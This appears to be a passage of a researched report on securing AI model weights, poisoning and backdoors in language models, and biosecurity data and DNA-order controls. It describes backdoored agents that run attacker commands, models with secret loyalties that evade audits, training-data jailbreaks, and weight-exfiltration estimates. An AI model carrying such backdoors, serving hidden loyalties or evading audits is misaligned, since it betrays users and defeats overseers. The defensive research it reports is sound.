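Insider programmes include vetting, monitoring for unusual behaviour and, at SL4, occasional tests of employees' integrity. They are meant to catch both planted applicants and trusted employees who change sides. Even senior staff can be disloyal. For example, Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, passed information about Israeli chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union.

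Supply-chain checks guard against attackers who never enter the company. Somebody who alters a software library or a chip before delivery may be able to read the weights once the company uses it. SL3 requires a full inventory of software, and SL5 extends its strict limits on software suppliers to hardware.

Network isolation forces remote hackers to rely on an insider or a device carried into the building. But a model that serves the public has to be reachable from outside. RAND's SL5 isolates every copy except those in commercial use, and RAND wanted further research on how to protect those copies. For now, a company may have to choose between selling a model and giving it the strongest protection.

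### Protecting weights while a model runs

A company can encrypt weights on a disk and in transit between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the computer at that moment can copy them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware that even the computer's administrator cannot read. The hardware can also prove to a remote machine which program it is running, so the owner can release the key only to approved software.

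RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found important gaps two years later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in the main processor could expose the weights too. Manufacturers also don't promise to resist physical attacks, which a state could carry out if it got an agent into a data centre.

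Current designs are also vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an intruder combines several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. One experimental design, Ascend-CC, leaves the main processor out of the protected system and has the chip verify the order of its tasks. A company could instead allow only a fixed set of programs, after checking that no combination of them leaks data. This would not require the chip maker's cooperation, but it would create more work for the company's engineers.

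*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for hardware built to protect weights in places where existing confidential computing is not secure enough, such as highly sensitive government sites. RAND had proposed something similar, a sealed device that would run a model for users without releasing the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are very large files, which helps defenders. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, and an intruder who sends them out at 1 megabyte a second needs about 23 days. A device that caps the outgoing flow can extend this to centuries, and it keeps working even if the intruder controls every computer behind it. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour.

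The table below shows how long stealing the 2-terabyte model would take at each speed. It also shows the chance that an intruder sending 1 megabyte a second would finish undetected if defenders had a 10 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day.

| Compression | Data to send | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at that speed | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
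| None | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 9% | 571 years |
| 4-fold | 500 gigabytes | 6 days | 54% | 143 years |
| 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 86% | 36 years |
| 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 6 hours | 98% | 6 years |

Fourfold compression is routine, because companies often run models at 4 bits per parameter. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress the weights much further. Unlike a company, a thief doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly. The thief can also accept damage to the weights and repair it later with more training, which costs far less than training a new model.

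Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They did the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. With Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, this compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter. They repaired the model using about 0.01 per cent as much text as its developers had used, and it lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Random weights that received the same repair did no better than guessing, so the model's ability must have survived in the compressed file.

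Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They suggest, on weaker evidence, that Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, might shrink 160-fold. Its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the researchers did not show that a model compressed that far still works. The largest AI companies' models are even larger, so if larger models are easier to compress, 16-fold may be an underestimate for them.

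RAND advised companies to set output limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they appear, and preferably smaller still. Sixteen-fold compression exceeds that minimum margin. If a company limits output to 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, stealing them takes 100 years without compression, about six years with 16-fold compression and one year with 100-fold compression.

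Limits on individual researchers need the same check. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved person, with perhaps 50 people in total. One researcher using the whole quota to steal the 2-terabyte model would need more than ten years, even with 16-fold compression. Intruders who controlled all 50 accounts would need about ten weeks, so the cap on the number of accounts matters as much as the quota.

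### Hiding weights in a chatbot's answers

A public service has to send data to its customers, and an intruder can hide stolen weights among the answers. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who has already broken into the server, opens many customer accounts and receives a piece of the model through each. The number of days this takes is

T = M / (c · E · N · s)

where M is the size of the weights, c the compression, E the output that each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If defenders detect the theft on any given day with probability p, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

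Suppose the attacker has 10,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what they receive. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, roughly 30 kilobytes, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take about 180 years, or 11 years with 16-fold compression. If each account instead receives half an hour of speech a day, roughly 14 megabytes, the theft would take about 139 days, or 9 days with the same compression. Services that produce sound, pictures and video are therefore much harder to protect in this way than services that produce only text.

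Brown and colleagues tested three defences: making weights harder to compress, repeatedly changing the system so that an intruder has trouble finding the weights, and putting a hidden mark in the weights that identifies the owner. They favour the mark because it is cheap and reasonably robust, but it helps only after the theft, and only if the stolen model turns up somewhere the owner can examine it.

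The stronger protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 included limits on outgoing data, which it called preliminary. RAND's specialists had argued heatedly about whether such limits were extremely useful and easy to work with, or ineffective and very disruptive. The calculations suggest that the answer depends largely on the system, since a research server that returns a few results a day can operate under a tight cap and a video service cannot. Limits on network traffic also don't prevent someone from physically removing a disk.

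### Blueprints for SL3 and SL5

RAND's 2024 report outlined each level but was not a standard that an engineer could follow. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies the third level through 262 controls adapted from the US government's main catalogue of security measures. The controls address 31 of the most feasible methods of attack, and RAND thinks a company could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. A company that met all 262 would still have no assurance that its weights were safe from a major state.

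The *SL5 Standard* that Thiergart and colleagues wrote is for the hardest case. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, governments and data-centre operators. The group wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, therefore concentrates on work that has to start years ahead:

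| What must start early | What the draft asks for | Why it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Rooms without windows, with shielding against radio and sound leaks and a double set of locked doors at every entrance | Builders cannot easily add these to a finished data centre |
| Chips | Processors that protect their own memory, encrypt traffic between chips and resist tampering | Manufacturers fix a chip's security features early in its design |
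| Staff | Five grades of vetting, with two people from the highest grade present whenever anyone is in a secure area | Companies need a supply of vetted people before they open the site |
| Suppliers | Continuous checks on every supplier, and inspection of critical parts for tampering | Companies may have to find new suppliers and change their contracts |

The design centres on weight enclaves, small isolated networks that hold the weights and little else. Each enclave stays within one building, and a physical device limits what can leave it. Engineers must test and sign every program before it runs inside the enclave. Most experiments run on a wider network outside, which also has no internet connection. To reduce outgoing data, the enclave can discard a model's step-by-step reasoning and send out only the answer.

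A company that followed the draft would work very differently from today's AI developers. It would have to use encrypted disks for any transfer larger than the cap, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even the best encryption could protect long-distance links from a state. They also doubt that private vetting is good enough, since companies lack a government's legal powers and access to intelligence. They expect some companies may need government help.

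The draft assumes that the company mainly uses its best model for its own research. This avoids much of the conflict between isolating the model and selling access to it, because a model that designs the next model may be worth more for internal research than as a product. A company that depends on customers paying for the same model still faces the full conflict.

Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but the task force says they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The case that the design would stop a top-priority state operation rests on expert judgement, and Thiergart and colleagues claim only that it plausibly could.

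### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah, the report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between industry and government. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), Anthropic also disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. If so, RAND could have missed weaknesses as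 well as strong defences.

Anthropic's own statements also support the broader conclusion, so it does not depend on the unnamed sources. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said its safeguards were not meant to handle sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer met that standard. In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic says it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its readiness in several areas, including protection against theft.

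Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that even SL3 was well below what a company needs to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies spent too little on security given the risks they describe, and should be required to do more.

Developers have secured model weights more slowly than the technology allowed. In its first full report, published in May 2024, RAND named seven priorities, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to access them and hardening the interfaces to them. RAND said that none was widely used but that companies could adopt them all within a year. If the ratings are right, two of the best-funded developers had still not clearly reached SL3 two and a half years later.

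### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Models from Meta and Mistral had leaked earlier, but both developers had already given copies to selected outsiders. Intruders had also broken into AI companies' systems by then, and the report gives the example of a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

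News coverage of the December 2026 ratings treats weight theft as a danger but mentions no confirmed case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the best-documented 2026 incident at a leading developer, in which a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so closing the route ended the contractors' access.

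The lack of confirmed thefts is reasonable evidence that no criminal group has stolen a leading model and sold or published it, since others would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. An intelligence service could run the weights on its own computers and would want to keep the theft secret, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. The developer might find out only if a defector talked or if the developer's hidden mark turned up in someone else's model.

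## Tampering with models, data and laboratory systems

Stealing a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged, but if an attacker alters the original, its owner may go on trusting and using it for months. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility changed the speed of uranium centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, so they had little reason to suspect the software when centrifuges broke.

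The damage from tampering grows until somebody notices it. Suppose an intruder alters the software of a medical laboratory that tests 2,000 samples a week, so that it misreports 1 per cent of them. After nine months about 780 results are wrong, but the laboratory has to recheck all 78,000 because it can't tell which ones. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine the same problem on a national scale in 2028, when a foreign intelligence service poisons a popular coding model that then writes subtle flaws into American software for nine months. When the developer finds out, nobody can separate the safe code from the rest.

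Tampering is not always worse than theft. An owner who discovers tampering can restore a clean copy, if one exists, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model passes ordinary tests. A programmer reading conventional software line by line may spot a malicious instruction, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way.

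Some tampering is easier to detect. Routine performance tests will probably catch an attacker who only makes a model worse at its job, and repeated questioning should reveal a general political slant. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, where a model serves somebody's interests across many situations without a trigger. They think current models can't scheme on an attacker's behalf but may soon be able to. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a leading model in public use that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this may not have been deliberate.

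An outsider can publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as one possible route and offers a way to estimate how much planted text survives when developers collect and clean their data. An employee who can edit the smaller, private datasets used in later stages of training has much more control than an outsider, who has no say in how data is collected and cleaned. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but they also warn about senior executives, who can often override security controls.

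### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, found that poisoning a model with a simple backdoor does not require control of a fixed percentage of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that it did, which would make poisoning harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

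Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. They tested the backdoor on 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase.

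The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and earlier research found it harder to make a model write flawed code or ignore its safeguards. The study also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that teaches commercial models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a separate experiment, extra training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

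Souly and colleagues produced a more harmful backdoor by poisoning the data used in later training, which made the model obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But developers usually keep this data private, so an attacker would probably need an insider or a corrupt supplier.

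### Backdoors in AI agents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful backdoor that entered only through public pretraining text. They trained small models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and kept all later training clean. The backdoor made an agent fetch and run a program of the attacker's choice. One kind of trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, while the attacker had to plant the other in something the agent would read.

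The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Trigger in the user's own request | Trigger planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived the clean training and was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

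However, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, or roughly half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a planted trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Even that rate could matter in an agent with millions of users, but the study does not show that a few hundred web pages are enough to hijack one.

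The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this. There is little evidence from real products. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used public code repositories to get text into DeepSeek R1's training data, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote.

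### Searching a finished model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could recover the trigger. The defender had the weights and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves never found the trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards without using the backdoor.

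A cruder method, which tried each of about 24,000 words and word fragments on some 150 prompts, did better. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list. A real defender would not know what to include, and if the trigger could be any two entries together, they would have to try about 576 million combinations. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

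Another approach is to let a model write freely, in case it repeats poisoned text it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 1 of 512 such samples from one backdoored model had anything to do with the backdoor.

Secret loyalties may be harder still to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. The standard prompting methods they tested found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no method succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time. Checks of the training data did identify poisoned examples, but less precisely when those examples were rarer. Developers can run such checks, but a hospital or government department that buys a finished model usually cannot.

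### From a file to a test tube

Automation gives attackers a similar opportunity in biology. A researcher may design a gene on a computer, order the DNA online, have a robot mix it with other liquids and send the product to a sequencer. Each machine follows the file it receives. A technician might notice that a tube holds ten times too much liquid, but a robot won't unless somebody has programmed it to check. Experiments also often fail without any tampering, so a researcher whose files have been altered may blame the cells and start again.

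DNA can also be used to attack a computer. In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017) had a strand of DNA made that encoded malicious software. After a sequencer had read the strand and a program had processed the resulting file, the code could give an outsider control of the computer. According to R&D World, the team had first added a known security flaw to the program.

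The demonstration therefore shows that DNA can carry an attack, but not that this attack would have worked on an ordinary laboratory's computers. Most intruders would find a deceptive email much easier. More practically, the sequencing programs the team examined did not follow good security practice, according to the University of Washington's page about the project. In 2023 US authorities warned that a software flaw in several Illumina sequencers could let an outsider change the machines' results over a network. They knew of no case of anyone exploiting it.

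In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel described how malicious software on a biologist's computer could change the sequence in a DNA order before it reached the manufacturer. The customer would then receive the wrong DNA, even though both they and the manufacturer had acted honestly. The researchers also disguised 50 sequences of concern, and 16 of them got past a screening method based on US government guidance. The attack would fail if the customer checked the delivered DNA against an unaltered copy of the design.

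Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories, without an outside company. Any check on a sequence then has to run on the machine or over its network connection, where the owner or an intruder may be able to interfere with it. Current machines mostly make short strands that users must join together, which takes skill. A single corrupted software update from the manufacturer could also reach every machine.

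In a remotely operated laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry them out. Customers never see the samples and have to trust the data they get back. An intruder who took over a customer's account could change an experiment from another country. But these laboratories can log every instruction and movement automatically, which may make tampering easier to trace than in a laboratory that relies on handwritten notes.

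### Attacks on laboratories and drug makers

Most documented attacks in this field have involved theft or disruption. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread around the world and disabled computers at the drug company Merck. The company had to borrow doses of its own Gardasil vaccine from a US government stockpile. In 2021 hackers gained access to systems at an Oxford University biology laboratory, including controls for equipment that prepared samples.

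The clearest case of alteration involved documents. In 2020, hackers stole files about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency, and some appeared online the following January. The agency said that somebody had altered part of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. No public report appears to confirm that an attacker has secretly changed a biological product, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful attack might look like a bad batch.

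### Countermeasures and their limits

**Provenance records** show where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. If a developer discovers poisoned data, the records help it find the rest and identify the affected models. They can't show that the original text was trustworthy, even if it came from a familiar source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

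Filters can remove some poisoned documents. One that caught 60 per cent of 250 would leave 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who expected a filter could publish more. A filter that caught 99.9 per cent of 250,000 poisoned documents would still leave 250. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned text can resemble ordinary technical writing, so a filter strict enough to catch it may also discard a lot of useful data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

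**Signing data and code** makes later changes detectable. A computer calculates a short value, called a hash, from a file, and a different file will almost certainly give a different hash. The person who approves the file signs the hash digitally. Anyone can then check that a company is running the model it approved, or that a synthesiser has received the design a scientist signed. The signature doesn't show whether the file was sound when the person signed it. During training there is also no fixed file to check, because the weights change at every step.

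A developer could instead save a copy of the model at every step, but 100,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model would fill 200,000 terabytes.

**Reproducible training** would let an auditor repeat some or all of a training run and compare the results. Small differences in how chips calculate can currently make two runs diverge even when nobody has tampered with either, and repeating a whole run takes about as much computation as the first. The method can reveal that somebody replaced the weights or secretly changed the training procedure. But if the training data was already poisoned, a perfect repeat would reproduce the backdoor.

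Independent checks of the finished product work better for DNA than for AI. A laboratory can sequence a delivered strand on a machine unconnected to the one that made it and compare every letter with a copy of the design kept offline, though this fails if an attacker altered the design before anyone made the copy. An AI model has no comparable list of correct behaviours to check against.

**Separation of duties** means that no single person can change a dataset, approve the change and release the resulting model. It makes secret tampering harder for employees, and for executives if the rule is enforced on them too. Companies can also split knowledge of their data filters between teams, but then fewer people understand the whole system well enough to notice a mistake.

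Because all these checks can fail, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control a model's actions. An agent must still issue the harmful command, whatever trigger the attacker chose. The user can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky steps. These controls work less well against a coding model that inserts a subtle flaw, since each line it writes may look reasonable. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work.

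### Is integrity neglected?

Banerjee and Aarne think tampering gets less attention than outages or theft. Companies already have good reason to prevent outages, which lose them customers immediately. RAND has defined levels of protection against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 specialists, gives their view some support. None of its top ten priorities deals specifically with poisoned data or backdoored models, although the first, a national deterrence strategy, covers sabotage as well as theft.

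But many defences against theft also prevent tampering. An intruder who cannot reach the weights cannot replace them, and rules that require two people to approve copying the weights can also cover changes to them. The gap is probably widest for public training data and laboratory equipment, which security around the weights does not protect. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their text before the defender inspects the data and the model, but this advantage helps little if the inspection misses the backdoor.

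Counting known incidents can't show whether organisations neglect integrity, because the best tampering stays hidden. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, they neglect it if the next dollar spent on integrity would prevent more loss than the next dollar spent on stopping theft. Controlled exercises could help estimate this. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise tests in which private security firms try to poison leading models. A laboratory could similarly have an outside team change one letter in a harmless DNA design and record how long staff take to notice. If organisations caught most simulated thefts but missed most simulated alterations, they would have good reason to move money towards integrity.

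## Protecting biological data, designs and DNA orders

Checking files for tampering protects a laboratory's own experiments, but it does not stop a dangerous user from downloading the same files. Biosecurity specialists have proposed controls for when scientists share data, when developers release AI models trained on it, and when a company turns a design into DNA.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Academic developers of biological AI usually publish their models, and many would resist restricting access to them. In the *Bioinfohazards* episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explains that she and her colleagues therefore looked for a control that would still allow open models. They chose to control data, because the most sensitive kinds require a laboratory, money and expert staff to produce. The National Academies'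 *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on large datasets.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data. Some of the same researchers set out this idea in *Science*. The levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels that laboratories use. Each level includes the technical measures of the one below.

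| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who may use the data | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity | Hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
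| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a stated purpose | A secure research environment, decoy data that reveals intruders |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance | Facial recognition, full records of where data came from, monitoring across institutions |

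In a secure research environment, scientists send their programs to the data and never receive a copy of it. Staff check the results before releasing them, and can withhold the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Medical researchers already work this way on the British platform OpenSAFELY, which lets them analyse the health records of most of the population without seeing any individual's file.

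Suppose a university group collects samples from wild birds and studies a family of viruses that can cause pandemics in animals and people. The samples also contain thousands of bacterial genomes, which are BDL-0, so the group can post them online as it would today. The plain genomes of the viruses are BDL-1, so a student elsewhere could download them after registering. The group then tests which animals each virus can infect. When these results are linked to the genomes, they are BDL-2.

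Measurements of how well human antibodies block each natural virus would be BDL-3. A vaccine researcher who wanted them would describe a project, obtain approval and work inside the secure environment. If the group found variants that evaded immunity better than any known natural virus, the data linking the genetic changes to that effect would be BDL-4. One project can produce data at all five levels. The group could keep much of its work open by storing the parts separately, because a combined file would presumably need the controls of its most sensitive part.

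Bloomfield and colleagues say that the vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0. When asked whether this meant 99 per cent, Pannu called that "a pretty good guess" but said she had no numbers to base it on, because nobody keeps a full inventory. She thinks BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Her estimate is least certain for private companies, whose research is harder to see than government-funded work. The rules would cover only new data, so data that is already public would stay public.

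The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genomes, to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function, and models trained on sequences designed bacteriophages in 2025. If sequences are enough, much of the dangerous material would be in BDL-1, where access requires little more than a registration form. Some of the proposed technology is also immature. Editing the data may remove hidden marks, and it may be impossible to conceal data from users throughout a research project.

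### The COVID-19 objection

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, points out that scientists need pathogen data most urgently when the case for restricting it is strongest. Early in 2020, laboratories around the world measured how the new coronavirus attached to human cells and which mutations helped it escape antibodies. Many of those results would probably have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

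Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide when an outbreak qualifies. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. An exception tied to either declaration would have come too late for some of the most useful early work, because Moderna and BioNTech had already begun designing vaccines.

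The proposal has other safeguards against delay. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, using clear written rules, and a committee would have to review the classification by a deadline. Researchers could appeal the committee's decision to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues added these protections because committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to answer, and scientists find their decisions hard to challenge. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, so that neither the scientists nor the agency funding them would be the final judge.

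Deadlines and appeals would help with ordinary research, but even a two-week review is slow in the first month of an epidemic. Governments could reduce this delay by approving vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance. The coronavirus genome would have been BDL-1, so those users could have downloaded it at once. They could also have consulted earlier restricted work, which matters because vaccine designers in 2020 relied on what scientists had learned from the SARS virus years before. Advance approval would do less for small laboratories that nobody had thought to include. An exception that began automatically when health authorities reported a new virus would help them more than one that required a panel to meet first, though nobody could take the data back if the panel later disagreed.

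### Managed access to biological AI models

Publishing the weights of a model trained on restricted data gives away much of what the restrictions protected. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), therefore sorts models into four levels of risk. A model's level depends mainly on how far somebody could misuse its capabilities. The level rises if the model learned from new laboratory data, works across many organisms or produces designs unlike anything in nature.

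| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins bind to one another | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many organisms' sequences, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs versions of one common gene-therapy virus | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
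| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

An online service requires the same checks as the full model one level lower, because the host can monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place. A developer also has to consider the training data, because a skilled team with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

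At level 2, a developer might only confirm an email address and an affiliation. Level 3 could add a video call or an identity document, and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also check the user's project, for example by reading the grant documents or contacting a colleague.

Such checks favour well-known universities over new or poorly funded groups, particularly in the Global South. Several of the specialists Carter and Butchello interviewed therefore asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted the decisions to involve a person instead of relying on automated checks. An online service can also widen access, since many biologists lack the hardware or programming skill to run a large model themselves. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to users with a non-commercial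 affiliation.

The framework draws on interviews and a workshop, and nobody has yet measured how much misuse it would prevent. Carter and Butchello doubt that every small research team could maintain even the level 2 checks as staff leave, so they want shared platforms to run them. Yassif, who works on biological threats at NTI, says the organization plans to define the risk levels more precisely and help build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

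Another proposal, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, would require developers to weigh risks against benefits before training a model if they expect it to have a dangerous capability or plan to use sensitive data. Most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, so applying this requirement too broadly would mainly delay harmless work.

### Leaving viral data out of training

Developers can also publish a model but leave some data out of its training. Evo 2's developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. EvolutionaryScale similarly excluded viral proteins when training the open version of ESM3, which predicts and designs proteins.

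Both models performed worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Pannu, who took part in the Evo 2 work, says that model performed almost at random on some of them. The ESM3 result is better evidence that exclusion was the cause, because its developers could compare models trained with and without the data. Evo 2's developers had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could show only that the model did much worse on these viruses than on other organisms.

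Further training can weaken the protection that comes from excluding data. Bloomfield and colleagues report a later experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on viruses of the excluded kind. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses, including ones absent from the additional training, and at recognising coronavirus mutations that escape immunity. The experiment did not show that the altered model could design a working human virus, but it does show that leaving data out of an open model is a weak safeguard if the data remains easy to obtain.

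For this reason, controlling access to data and excluding data from training work better together. If the most informative new measurements stay in secure environments, developers can publish filtered models with less worry about what data users will add later. Outsiders still cannot judge what a company or government might achieve with private data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore argues that evaluators should account for the abilities a model could gain from additional data before it is released.

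### How companies check DNA orders

Someone still has to make whatever a model designs. Synthesis companies look for dangerous orders by using software to compare the requested sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and by having staff check the customer. Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The *synthetic nucleic acid screening* page from ASPR, the federal office that prepares for health emergencies, describes US government guidance that also asks both sides to keep records if the material changes hands.

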